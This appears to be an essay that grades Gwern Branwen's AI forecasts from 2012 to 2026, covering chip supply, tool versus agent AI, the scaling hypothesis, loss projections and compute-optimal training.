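# Gwern Branwen's AI forecasts, from the 2010s to 2026

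## From scepticism to deep learning, 2004–2019

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an American essayist and freelance researcher who writes about artificial intelligence, psychology and statistics on his website, Gwern.net. He began editing Wikipedia in January 2004 and has made more than 90,000 edits to it and its sister projects. He also posted for years on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. He read a great many papers but made his forecasts as an outsider. The past employers and clients listed on his page *About Gwern* include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2012 and 2013), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, but no company that trains AI systems.

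Most of those forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A person's estimate of when AGI will arrive is their timeline. The AI systems of the 2020s are built with deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Two measures of a training effort's size are compute, the total amount of calculation, and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the network. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that general intelligence will emerge from simple networks made large enough and trained on enough varied data. Readers associate Branwen with this hypothesis above all, but for about a decade he believed something close to the opposite.

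A forecast has *held up* if events matched its substance, *partly held up* if one important part came true and another did not, and *missed* if events contradicted it. It is *open* if nobody can judge it yet. Each grade needs a date because some of Branwen's 2012 forecasts concern the 2030s.

The evidence for what Branwen believed, and when, is uneven in quality. His essays and annual reviews from 2012 to 2019 date from the period, but he has kept revising them. The fullest account of his change of mind is *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a podcast interview he gave in August 2024, with hindsight.

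### The hardware argument

In the mid-2000s Branwen read the robotics researcher Hans Moravec and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In 2024 he recounted the connectionist argument he took from them, that intelligence comes from large networks of simple units, as in the brain. On this view, work on AI is more or less futile until researchers have about as much computing power as a brain, at which point they will be able to find the network design that matches it. People can therefore roughly estimate when AI will come by plotting the falling price of computation and extending the trend.

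Branwen thought this was "magical thinking". He saw algorithms as difficult mathematics that needed deep insight, and he saw no reason why a big enough supercomputer should produce the right one. He knew the argument but paid it little attention, though he followed the blog of Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who kept the argument's numbers up to date.

That memory is nearly twenty years old. It is credible mainly because he relied on the same distinction between hardware and insight in a 2012 essay.

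### Slowing Moore's Law

Moore's law is the long-running trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), Branwen asked whether governments could slow this trend, and whether doing so would change which kind of AI came first.

Branwen considered two kinds of artificial mind: whole brain emulation, which is a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain, and AGI that people design from scratch. He called emulation fairly straightforward engineering that would need enormous computing power. The estimates he cited ran from 10^18 to 10^43 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), which supercomputers would reach in 2019 and 2111 respectively. Designed AGI might need as much, or far less if someone found efficient algorithms. Faster hardware therefore favours emulation, while faster progress in mathematics favours designed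 AGI. A government that feared emulated minds, as many writers on the subject did, could shift the odds towards designed AGI by slowing the development of chips. Branwen said he could not make the case for doing so, and turned to whether it was feasible.

As of December 2026, Branwen's contrast between the two routes has proved wrong. Designed systems got far ahead of emulation by using hardware on a scale that he had expected only emulated brains to need. If a government had restricted chip production in 2012 to give designed AGI a head start, it would have slowed designed AGI. The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 FLOPS in 2022, three years later than the estimate, and nobody has emulated a human brain. His broader premise, that changes in Moore's law affect what AI software people can create, has held up, and more strongly than his argument needed.

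One can defend the younger Branwen a little here, because insight did matter. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that also reasoned from computing power, and credits it with getting scaling right. But according to a passage from it quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecast was close on hardware prices and willingness to spend, and badly wrong on algorithms, which improved by 200 percent a year. In the 2024 interview, Branwen argued that what looks like insight is mostly trial and error, which needs compute. He gave the example of residual networks, a design that lets researchers train very deep networks. Someone published the idea in 1988, at a scale too small to be useful, and it changed the field only in 2015. If he is right, slower chips would also have slowed progress in algorithms.

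His claim that chip manufacturing was concentrated and extremely expensive, and would stay so, has held up better as of December 2026. He counted fewer than 14 companies that made most of the world's chips, and cited a tally in which 20 manufacturers could make chips at the old 130-nanometre scale but only five at 22 or 20 nanometres. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. Today three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, compete to make the most advanced chips.

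He added that it was "not impossible" for a single leading factory to pass $100 billion, adjusted for inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s. That could still happen, but the figure looks too high. The essay now gives four figures for TSMC factories: over $9.3 billion in 2012, over $26 billion for one due to be started in 2015, $20 billion in an estimate from 2017, and over $32 billion for one planned for 2028. From the first figure to the last, costs double about every nine years, compared with every three or four in the rules of thumb he quoted. At the slower pace, a factory would reach $100 billion in the 2040s, or later after adjusting for inflation. TSMC put the cost of its whole Arizona programme at $165 billion in 2025, but that covers six factories, an average of under $28 billion each.

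Branwen collected examples of accidents to show how fragile such an industry is. In December 2010, a 0.07-second power dip at a Toshiba plant cut the company's quarterly output of flash memory by 20 percent and the world's by 7.5 percent. The floods in Thailand in October 2011 hit a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing, and he used them to make a quantitative forecast. Drive prices had been halving every year. He thought the floods had set this trend back two years, and that prices would then go on halving from the higher level without catching up to the old trend.

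| Date | Forecast, gigabytes per dollar | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.55 | 22.34 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23.25 |
| March 2014 | 53.57 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 78.95 | 33 |

All four forecasts missed, by a growing margin, and Branwen marked them wrong himself. Recovery was even slower than he had thought, so the error was at least in the direction of his thesis. But it is weak evidence about chip factories, because hard-drive makers were merging down to three firms in the same years, and he conceded that less competition may explain part of why prices stayed high.

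He ruled out terrorists exploiting the fragility of chip factories, because the plants are huge, remote and cheap to guard, and small groups are bad at sustained campaigns. He thought states could do it, because nobody can hide a factory that draws some 60 megawatts and needs miles of pipe for purified water. Drawing on the example of nuclear proliferation, where 67 years after Hiroshima only eight countries had the bomb and newcomers still built crude ones, he concluded that cutting-edge technology is easier to suppress than old technology. He also put the chance that any state would bomb a chip factory to delay AGI at practically zero. No state has done so, but the forecast has no end date and could still prove wrong.

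In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and the Netherlands and Japan followed with controls on machines. This is good evidence for Branwen's central point that a handful of governments can control access to leading-edge computing. But he imagined a world body or a coalition slowing everyone, whereas the United States wanted to slow a rival while its own companies sped up, and Moore's law continued outside China. The policy has also been unsteady. Branwen's *‘AI economics’ directory* lists a report on the 2025 arrangement under which Nvidia and AMD pay the US government 15 percent of their Chinese chip revenue in return for export licences. As of December 2026, his claim that states could steer progress through chip factories has partly held up. His prediction that China would almost certainly refuse to join a worldwide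 slowdown has not been tested.

### Tools that become agents

By 2016 Branwen was writing about learning systems in much more detail. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool, which would remove much of the danger. A tool works out which action would best serve a goal and shows it to a person, while an agent also carries it out. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to the user.

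Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), replied that the arrangement would not last, for two reasons.

One pressure is economic. If a human check takes a share *h* of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading system whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed this way. The check holds the process back more as the machine improves. Branwen pointed to chess played by teams of a human and a computer. The human at first chose the moves, later picked among the computer's suggestions, and eventually mostly prepared openings, because human intervention during play had started to lose games. He accepted that law, fear of disasters and unusual situations might slow the change, but expected the pressure never to ease.

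The other reason, which was more original, concerns intelligence itself. A system that can act can also choose what to look at, how long to think, which data to learn from and when to consult an outside source. For example, a learner trying to find the point on a line where the answer switches from no to yes needs on the order of 100 random examples to get the error down to 1 percent. If it picks its own questions, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about seven. Branwen also offered a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act. He acknowledged that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

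The economic forecast has held up as of December 2026. The market has so far favoured agents over the narrow tools that Eric Drexler argued in 2019 would win out economically despite the advantages of agency. Agents that write and run code, browse the web and operate a computer are now ordinary products. AI laboratories make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It. Progress has surprised even people who measure it professionally. In January 2026 a researcher at METR, which tests how long a task AI can complete, published forecasts for the year. Within weeks, her predictions for software engineering felt much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026).

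The argument about intelligence has only partly held up. Today's agents got most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which is pure tool training, and learned to act afterwards. Branwen had expected learners confined to a static dataset to fall behind, but for several years they were the best in the world. More recent results fit his argument better. *AI in 2025* reports that the models with the largest initial training runs lost that year to apparently smaller ones with better post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and act. It attributes this largely to the cost of running giant models, so the result doesn't prove that acting makes a system smarter.

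Branwen has expanded the essay since 2016. He added the remarks on GPT-3 later, and the line "And agent AIs want more agency" was still missing in December 2024, so neither counts as foresight.

### Coming round

In the 2024 interview Branwen dated the start of his conversion to AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. He thought it was an impressive success for connectionism but wondered whether it was a fluke. As he kept reading, he saw researchers go from one graphics processor to two and then eight, datasets and networks grow, and the same kind of network appear in new fields. He insists that he changed his mind gradually, without a moment of revelation, as results accumulated that fit Moravec's expectations better than his own.

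Branwen gave a similar account earlier, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, an undated draft for his 2019 annual review. There too he described years of reading papers with no single decisive result. He was struck that deep learning did best at perception, where older AI had always done worst, and that it improved as models grew. He was more cautious in the draft than in the interview, writing of a "nontrivial possibility" that refined versions of these networks, combined with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), would scale to human level.

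The accounts differ over AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. The draft calls it amazing that AlphaGo went from a hopeful prospect to "untouchably superhuman" within months, but Branwen wrote in *2018 News* that "no one paying attention was really surprised". The two can just about be reconciled, because he grants in the same review that some details did surprise people, including the timing, which was about ten years earlier than many would have predicted. In 2024 he added that people had over-reacted to AlphaGo, and that when reinforcement learning failed to get beyond games, he himself had wondered whether he had overshot. His comments on AI in the 2018 and 2019 reviews show no such doubt. In the first he called reinforcement learning "hot", and in the second he counted two more game-playing programs among the year's evidence for scaling.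 His disappointment in both years was with self-driving cars.

In the 2018 review, Branwen also made a forecast that few people noticed. He repeated a saying, which he credited from memory to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that deep learning could now do whatever a person does with less than a second of thought. He predicted that this limit would gradually lengthen as networks grew. The forecast has held up as of December 2026, when agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

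In 2024 he remembered being struck next by GPT-1 and its "sentiment neuron", a unit that had learned without instruction to track whether a review was favourable. OpenAI published that neuron in 2017, a year before GPT-1, so he seems to have conflated the two. He remembered GPT-2 more vividly. When he saw it summarise text on request in 2019, he asked himself whether he was living in Moravec and Kurzweil's world after all. Texts from that year support at least his claim to have been interested. He spent part of it training GPT-2 to write poetry, and in the October newsletter Branwen (2019) grouped AI papers under the heading "Matters Of Scale".

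In *2019 News*, Branwen called scaling the theme of 2019 and wrote that every year it looked more as if "the strong connectionist thesis is correct". He meant that AGI can come from training an extremely large number of fairly simple units for a long time on a wide variety of tasks. Such a system would develop meta-learning, the ability to pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples without further training, and would need no hand-built modules for logic or new type of computer. He cited Rich Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

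This forecast came five months before GPT-3 and is the best evidence that he did not adopt the view in hindsight. It is still unknown whether the recipe will reach AGI, but he has been right about what it could do without. The leading systems of December 2026 contain no hand-built reasoning modules and run on conventional digital chips. He was wrong about one detail. He expected the system to bootstrap itself "purely from the ultimate reward signals", but developers had it learn from human text first and added rewards later. In the 2024 interview he described his earlier view candidly and accurately, saying that before GPT it had seemed that AI would have to learn end to end from rewards.

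### Why it looked wrong for so long

The draft of *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* uses what it calls an epistemic trap to explain why Branwen and nearly everyone else dismissed Moravec, even though he had been roughly right since the 1990s.

A general method starts with few assumptions and has to learn everything from data, so it performs badly when computers are weak and data is scarce. A researcher who builds in some knowledge by hand gets better results at once. Nobody can see that this advantage won't last, because nobody can afford to run the general method at the scale where it would win. The general method therefore loses contests and funding, and its poor record makes any projection about future computers sound like an excuse. Large machines might have made it work, but finding the right techniques takes many failed runs, and no one will pay for those on a supercomputer when the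 method has a history of failure. This changes only when hardware becomes cheap enough for one researcher with one graphics processor to run as many failed experiments as necessary, and outsiders then see a sudden boom after decades of apparent stagnation.

Branwen concluded that there is no alternate history in which connectionism triumphs in the 1970s. He thought that inventing its main techniques earlier would have changed little, because the field already had enough ideas and lacked results. Residual networks fit this view well. But his conclusion can't be tested, and a patient government might have funded the work through its failures.

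The account is more convincing as history than as advice. An early method and a bad one look the same from inside the trap, so the argument doesn't justify backing whatever is losing. Branwen saw this difficulty. He wrote that he was normally willing to trust a trend line but could not remember any for connectionism, and asked which graph he should have believed. In 2024 he named one that most people had overlooked, from the scaling laws published in 2017 by researchers at Baidu, the Chinese internet company. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that describe how a model's errors shrink as it gets more data, parameters or compute. Baidu's curves showed no sign of levelling off.

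## The 2020 scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, using 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web. Branwen responded with *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which became his best-known writing on AI. He argued that GPT-3 was strong evidence for the view he had been moving towards for years, and made forecasts about what would follow.

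### Why GPT-3 mattered to him

Before GPT-3, researchers usually got a language model to do a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues instead put an instruction or some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text that GPT-3 had to continue, without changing the model's parameters. GPT-3 scored 71.2 percent on a general-knowledge quiz, beating fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4 percent, against a previous best of 68 percent. But it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

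Examples helped the larger models more than the smaller ones, and Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models might be better at meta-learning. They used the term cautiously, defining it to cover both learning a new task from the examples and recognising a task from the model's training.

Branwen was less cautious. He was struck that nobody had designed GPT-3 for meta-learning. Its architecture dated from 2018 and he considered it obsolete, yet meta-learning appeared once the network and its data were large enough. He used the phrase "blessings of scale" for this pattern, in which problems that seem to need clever new designs go away when a simple network gets bigger.

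He suggested a mechanism in which a big network contains a huge number of possible sub-models, and the ones that memorise are the quickest to learn. They do well at first, but none can memorise every sum on the internet. With enough data, the simplest sub-model that predicts all the sums is one that does arithmetic. Likewise, if the data contains thousands of slightly different tasks, the simplest solution is a general ability to learn tasks.

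GPT-3 surprised Gwern. He had expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters, and the results of other large models had suggested to him that the scaling curves were starting to bend, which would make going further hard to justify. His 2019 review had backed scaling as a route to AGI, but these doubts make it somewhat less impressive as a forecast. He credited a few "diehard connectionists" with foresight, including Moravec, Legg, and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI.

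### From predicting text to reasoning

The essay mainly argues that a model can't keep getting better at predicting text without eventually learning to reason. Branwen made the argument by describing a single training run in terms of the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, given in bits per character. He based the illustrative numbers on watching small networks that predict one character at a time.

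| What the model has learned | Loss, bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3–4 |
| Which words occur together | under 3 |
| Sentences that make some sense | about 2 |
| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| As much as a human reader | about 0.7 |

The early gains are large and easy, but later ones are tiny because the remaining mistakes are rare. Any reader would notice a model guessing at random whether Janelle is "he" or "she", but correcting this lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead lowers it by far less. So a model learns nearly everything people would call understanding, such as cause and effect, logic and other people's motives, while removing the last few tenths of a bit of loss. Branwen concluded that "nothing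 less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

He had known this argument for years and never found it convincing. It reminded him of algorithms that can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. He thought that learning from the rare, instructive cases might take more text than exists, that a model might keep absorbing facts without reaching abstraction, or that its architecture might be incapable of it. GPT-3 changed his mind because it seemed to show that none of these obstacles had stopped progress so far. His case therefore depends more on GPT-3's results than on the argument itself, and one experiment can't show how far the trend will go.

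### The loss projection

To estimate how far it might go, Branwen used scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found smooth ones for language models, although they noted that the loss must flatten out eventually. Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by another factor of 100 and saw at most a slight departure from it. Branwen took his formula from their graph:

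loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is the compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much compute gives 1.24, which is 28 percent lower. Because the exponent is small, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by only about a tenth.

Branwen also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but those numbers are in different units and the real fall was about a quarter. GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 10, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Branwen took the base-2 logarithm of 10, which gives 3.3 bits. The GPT-3 figure is in nats, which use the natural logarithm, because its curve continues the one from Kaplan and colleagues, who measured loss in nats. GPT-2's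 loss in nats is 2.3. Kaplan and colleagues' separate formula for model size also gives 2.3 for 1.5 billion parameters, and *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, puts a model of about GPT-2's size at 2.2.

The mistake doesn't affect the figure of 1.24, and correcting it helps Branwen's case. He had asked what a further fall of 30 percent would bring if a halving had brought meta-learning. Meta-learning had actually come with a fall of only a quarter, so a thousandfold increase in compute could be expected to bring a step at least as big as the last one. But he could not say which abilities would come with it, and he knew of nobody who could.

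In a footnote, and in an answer on LessWrong, he extrapolated from the formula. He guessed that GPT-3's loss was twice a human's, and by the formula, halving it would take 2.2 million times the compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, a run would reach that amount in 2027. He also estimated that if the cost of a given result kept halving every 16 months, the price of a human-level text predictor would fall from about $10 trillion in 2020 to $1 billion in 2038. He called the extrapolation irresponsible and presented the 2027 date as a reason to think the compute trend would break.

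It did break. According to the research group Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. The largest training run it knows of used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3's. As of December 2026, the 2027 date looks out of reach by this route, but the 2038 date is still possible.

Finnveden objected to Branwen's use of LAMBADA, one of the tests behind his guess about human performance. Branwen assumed that loss on LAMBADA would fall only as fast as loss on text in general, when it was falling much faster. The figure for human performance also had no source, as Branwen himself had said. Finnveden thought that if progress continued at the observed rate, about 10^27 operations might be enough to match paid online workers on the tests closest to plain text prediction. That is about 3,000 times GPT-3's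 compute, so Finnveden's criticism implied that Branwen had been too conservative.

The human benchmark is a more serious problem. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, or 0.62 bits per character at roughly four characters per token. By this estimate, its loss was already below the human figure of 0.7. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports a direct comparison in which models clearly outperformed humans, and notes that the LessWrong user FactorialCode had made a similar claim earlier. Branwen replied at the time that people were comparing results on different texts, and that GPT-3 still seemed well short of human performance. But he accepted that the argument would fail if a model matched people at prediction but not at reasoning.

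This evidence suggests that GPT-3 was such a model, and that human-level loss doesn't mark human-level intelligence. Models can learn a lot from an author's vocabulary or from memorised facts, which human readers mostly ignore. This doesn't rule out the weaker claim that models which predict better also tend to reason better. Brown and colleagues found that lower loss consistently improved performance on a wide range of language tasks.

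### Whether larger models would be smarter

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist, or nost (2021), accepted most of Branwen's premises, including that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would need a large share of human abilities. But nost disagreed about pace, arguing that the interesting abilities might require a final small reduction in loss that no feasible amount of compute would achieve. The main reason to think otherwise was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, but nost thought this improvement had been badly measured. On most tests, GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. A bigger model that gets more out of a prompt may also just be better at guessing what the person wants.

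Branwen had made the related point in the essay that prompting can show that a model has some piece of knowledge but never that it lacks it. He took this to mean that the benchmarks understated how good GPT-3 was, while nost took it to mean that nobody knew how good it was.

nost's sceptical forecast has turned out wrong as of December 2026. In the draft, nost predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal" and that little would come of their abstract reasoning, but AI systems now prove new theorems. The draft was published in November 2021 with a warning that its author no longer endorsed all of it. The progress since then only partly supports Branwen's view, because developers got much of the improvement in reasoning from post-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, which xAI trained on more data than any earlier model,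 was not judged markedly better than smaller rivals.

Branwen had another argument on LessWrong in late 2021, about whether GPT-3 had been a leap. His opponent plotted years of scores on Penn Treebank, a standard set of texts for testing prediction, and found that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Branwen replied that the trend was irrelevant, because nobody could tell from a Penn Treebank score when a model would become able to learn from examples, write useful code or hack computers. He thought the smooth curve was an average over hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which arrived abruptly.

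His opponent pointed out that Branwen relied on straight lines himself when they had compute on the horizontal axis. Another commenter who defended Branwen was challenged to name a sudden jump in advance. The GPT-3 results partly support both sides. Finnveden found that most kinds of task improved fairly steadily as loss fell, but arithmetic and unscrambling words showed no progress in the smaller models and then improved very fast. In arithmetic, there was a big jump between the 13-billion-parameter model and the full GPT-3. Sudden gains were therefore the exception among the abilities that people were measuring in 2020.

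### What the laboratories would do

Branwen's forecasts about companies depended on a distinction between two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, researchers who have an architecture that scales need only enlarge it, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He thought OpenAI was betting on this. He thought DeepMind held a weak version, in which AGI needs the right algorithms and researchers must find them one at a time, as if rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module, after which each module can be scaled up. He expected that programme to take another decade or two. As an outsider, he inferred DeepMind's view from its publications and public remarks.

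His general forecast, that scaling would continue by another 100 to 1,000 times, has held up as of December 2026. A thousand times GPT-3's compute is about 3 × 10^26 operations. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and Grok 4 reached about 5 × 10^26 that July. Compute therefore passed a thousand times GPT-3's level in 2025, about five years after the essay.

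He also thought that models with trillions of parameters would be useful and could be built for perhaps $10 million to $100 million. This was partly correct, since such models now exist, and Grok 4 reportedly has about 3 trillion parameters. But the largest are generally mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each input. Branwen had said these were not comparable to dense models like GPT-3, which use all of their parameters.

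He made one forecast for a named test, WinoGrande, which asks which of two things an ambiguous word refers to. Judging the graphs by eye, he thought models would solve it by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. GPT-3 scored 77.7 percent, and people score 94. GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent in 2023, closing more than half of the gap. Since then developers have moved to harder tests and seldom disclose the size of their models, so the forecast remains unresolved, though it looks sound.

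His claim that large text models would be vital components of later AI systems has held up well. In 2020 he also sketched, as a question, a system that he said would seem "ludicrously farfetched": a model 100 times larger, trained on text, video and other data, as the backbone of an agent that learns by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, including coding. In October 2025 he added a note answering the question with "Roughly, yes". The details differ, since he imagined an agent modelled on DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, but combining broad pretraining with reinforcement learning is now standard.

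His forecasts about the companies were much less reliable. He wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had the money, hardware and people to overtake OpenAI, but lacked "the courage of their convictions" and would not admit their mistake until it was too late. In late October 2020 he noted that no dense model had passed even 17 billion parameters in the five months since GPT-3. Within weeks DeepMind was training Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters, which it announced a year later. As of December 2026 his forecast has partly held up. Google did hesitate, as he predicted. It was slow to turn such work into products and had to scramble after ChatGPT, but it was not too late to catch up, and Google is now one of the leading developers.

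He suspected that people overestimated Chinese AI, because easy money for surveillance and online shopping drew companies away from more ambitious work. He hedged this claim heavily, but it looks worse now than it did then. Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance trained its Doubao-pro model with about 80 times GPT-3's compute.

His clearest miss was claiming that GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Epoch AI found that the number of large language models rose rapidly after 2021. If the trend it describes continues, around 30 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. In his defence, ChatGPT arguably did more than GPT-3 to start the race. But he had seen that the results were public, the method was simple and a rival could easily afford it, and he gave more weight to his low opinion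 of the rivals.

### His charge against the experts

Branwen ended the essay by attacking AI researchers who had dismissed scaling. He wrote that as forecasters they had "no coherent model of how AI progress happens" and did not learn from failed predictions. He thought they mainly wanted to stay respectable and calm the public, and would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true.

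The researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts in 2016, and about 740 in 2022, when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events up to 2023. The 2016 group did remarkably well. They were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and their median date for AI writing a good high-school history essay, 2023, was exactly right. These results appear to refute Branwen.

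The experts surveyed in 2022 did very poorly. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected, and none arrived later. Some had been reached before the survey. For example, the experts expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program had already beaten top players in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take four to ten years.

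Alexander suspects that the earlier success was partly luck. In both surveys the experts put tasks that sounded moderately hard about five to ten years away, and in 2016 that was correct. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 the experts' median date for machines that outdo people at every task was 2061, but when Grace asked about every occupation it was 2138. People with a worked-out model of AI progress would not give answers 77 years apart to nearly the same question, so Branwen was largely right on this point.

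His explanation of their motives is weaker. Planned Obsolescence describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters, who had no research programme to defend, predicted that the best model would score about 13 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. It scored 50 percent. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the contest, had expected even slower progress. But he learned from the failed prediction. When he made new forecasts a year later for the same mathematics test and for a broad test of knowledge, both results fell near the middle of his range.

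## The two-year forecast of May 2022

In May 2022, on the second anniversary of the GPT-3 paper, Branwen wrote a Reddit post, now on his website as *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that reviewed the past two years of progress and listed what he expected from the next two. The post is hasty, as he admits, and gives no probabilities. But it names particular technologies and has a deadline, May 2024, which makes it the easiest of his texts to grade. He has since added comments in square brackets, some dated 2025, and a mention of a third-party evaluation from October 2024.

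| What he expected | His later comment | May 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More large gains from letting models reason in writing | The gains have still not run out (2025) | Held up | Held up |
| PaLM stays the largest dense model | None | Held up | Held up, on published sizes |
| Mixtures of experts may become genuinely useful | They did, in a very different form | Held up | Held up |
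| Voice and transcription all but solved; someone will generate music | Suno and Udio did, and "got sued" | Held up | Held up |
| Video is the next medium to fall | None | Partly held up | Held up |
| Theorem proving may be near a "phase transition" | None | Open | Held up |
| A bigger Gato handles robots, code, chat and office work | ChatGPT killed the research | Missed | Partly held up |
| Big companies too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access | "The most important wrong prediction" | Missed | Missed |
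| No major progress in self-driving cars | None | Missed | Missed |
| Chinese AI "overrated probably" | None on the verdict itself | Held up | Missed |
| The largest vision models resist adversarial examples | Not proven; researchers gave up on it (2025) | Missed | Open |
| Continual learning comes naturally from training online | Research supports it; nobody uses it yet | Missed | Open |

### Right on time

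Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters (AIwire, 2022), about three times as many as GPT-3. Branwen predicted that no dense model would be larger. He based this on a DeepMind result from March 2022.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger network and more text. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, so more of one means less of the other. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

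loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a small network and the third is the penalty for too little training. The best split of compute balances the two penalties. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the network 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a network makes as it trains, which developers lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for lowering it in every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

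To test this, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60 percent. The forecasters in Steinhardt's 2021 contest had expected only 63.4 percent by June 2023. By the same analysis, a model with 520 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens and about 60 times Gopher's compute. Megatron-Turing NLG, which was slightly bigger, had trained on 270 billion tokens.

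Branwen concluded that developers would stop enlarging dense networks and train them properly instead. Judging by published model sizes, he was right. The largest dense model of known size released since then is Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, so it also roughly fulfilled his forecast of a fully trained model on PaLM's scale, two months late. He had expected very few people to get to experiment with such a model, but Meta let anyone download it.

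The forecast has held up longer than his reason for it. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a dense model of a trillion parameters would be optimal at about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, and xAI used about four times that much compute on Grok 4. Developers could have justified building a model larger than PaLM by then, but big models are expensive to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that is cheap to use make it smaller and train it for far longer.

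Those who still wanted more parameters turned to mixtures of experts. Branwen's forecast that these might become useful was bolder than it looks now, because Hoffmann and colleagues had reported evidence that the advantage of such models shrank as they grew (though they thought the study they cited might understate the benefit). The forecast came true before the deadline, with Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemini 1.5. Branwen had doubted the usual design, in which a router sends each token to a few sub-networks. He now says he was right, arguing that the models of 2025 use many small experts and are "scarcely recognizable" as descendants of the old ones. He gives himself too much credit, because DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of December 2024, has 256 small experts in most of its layers but still uses a router to pick eight of them for each token.

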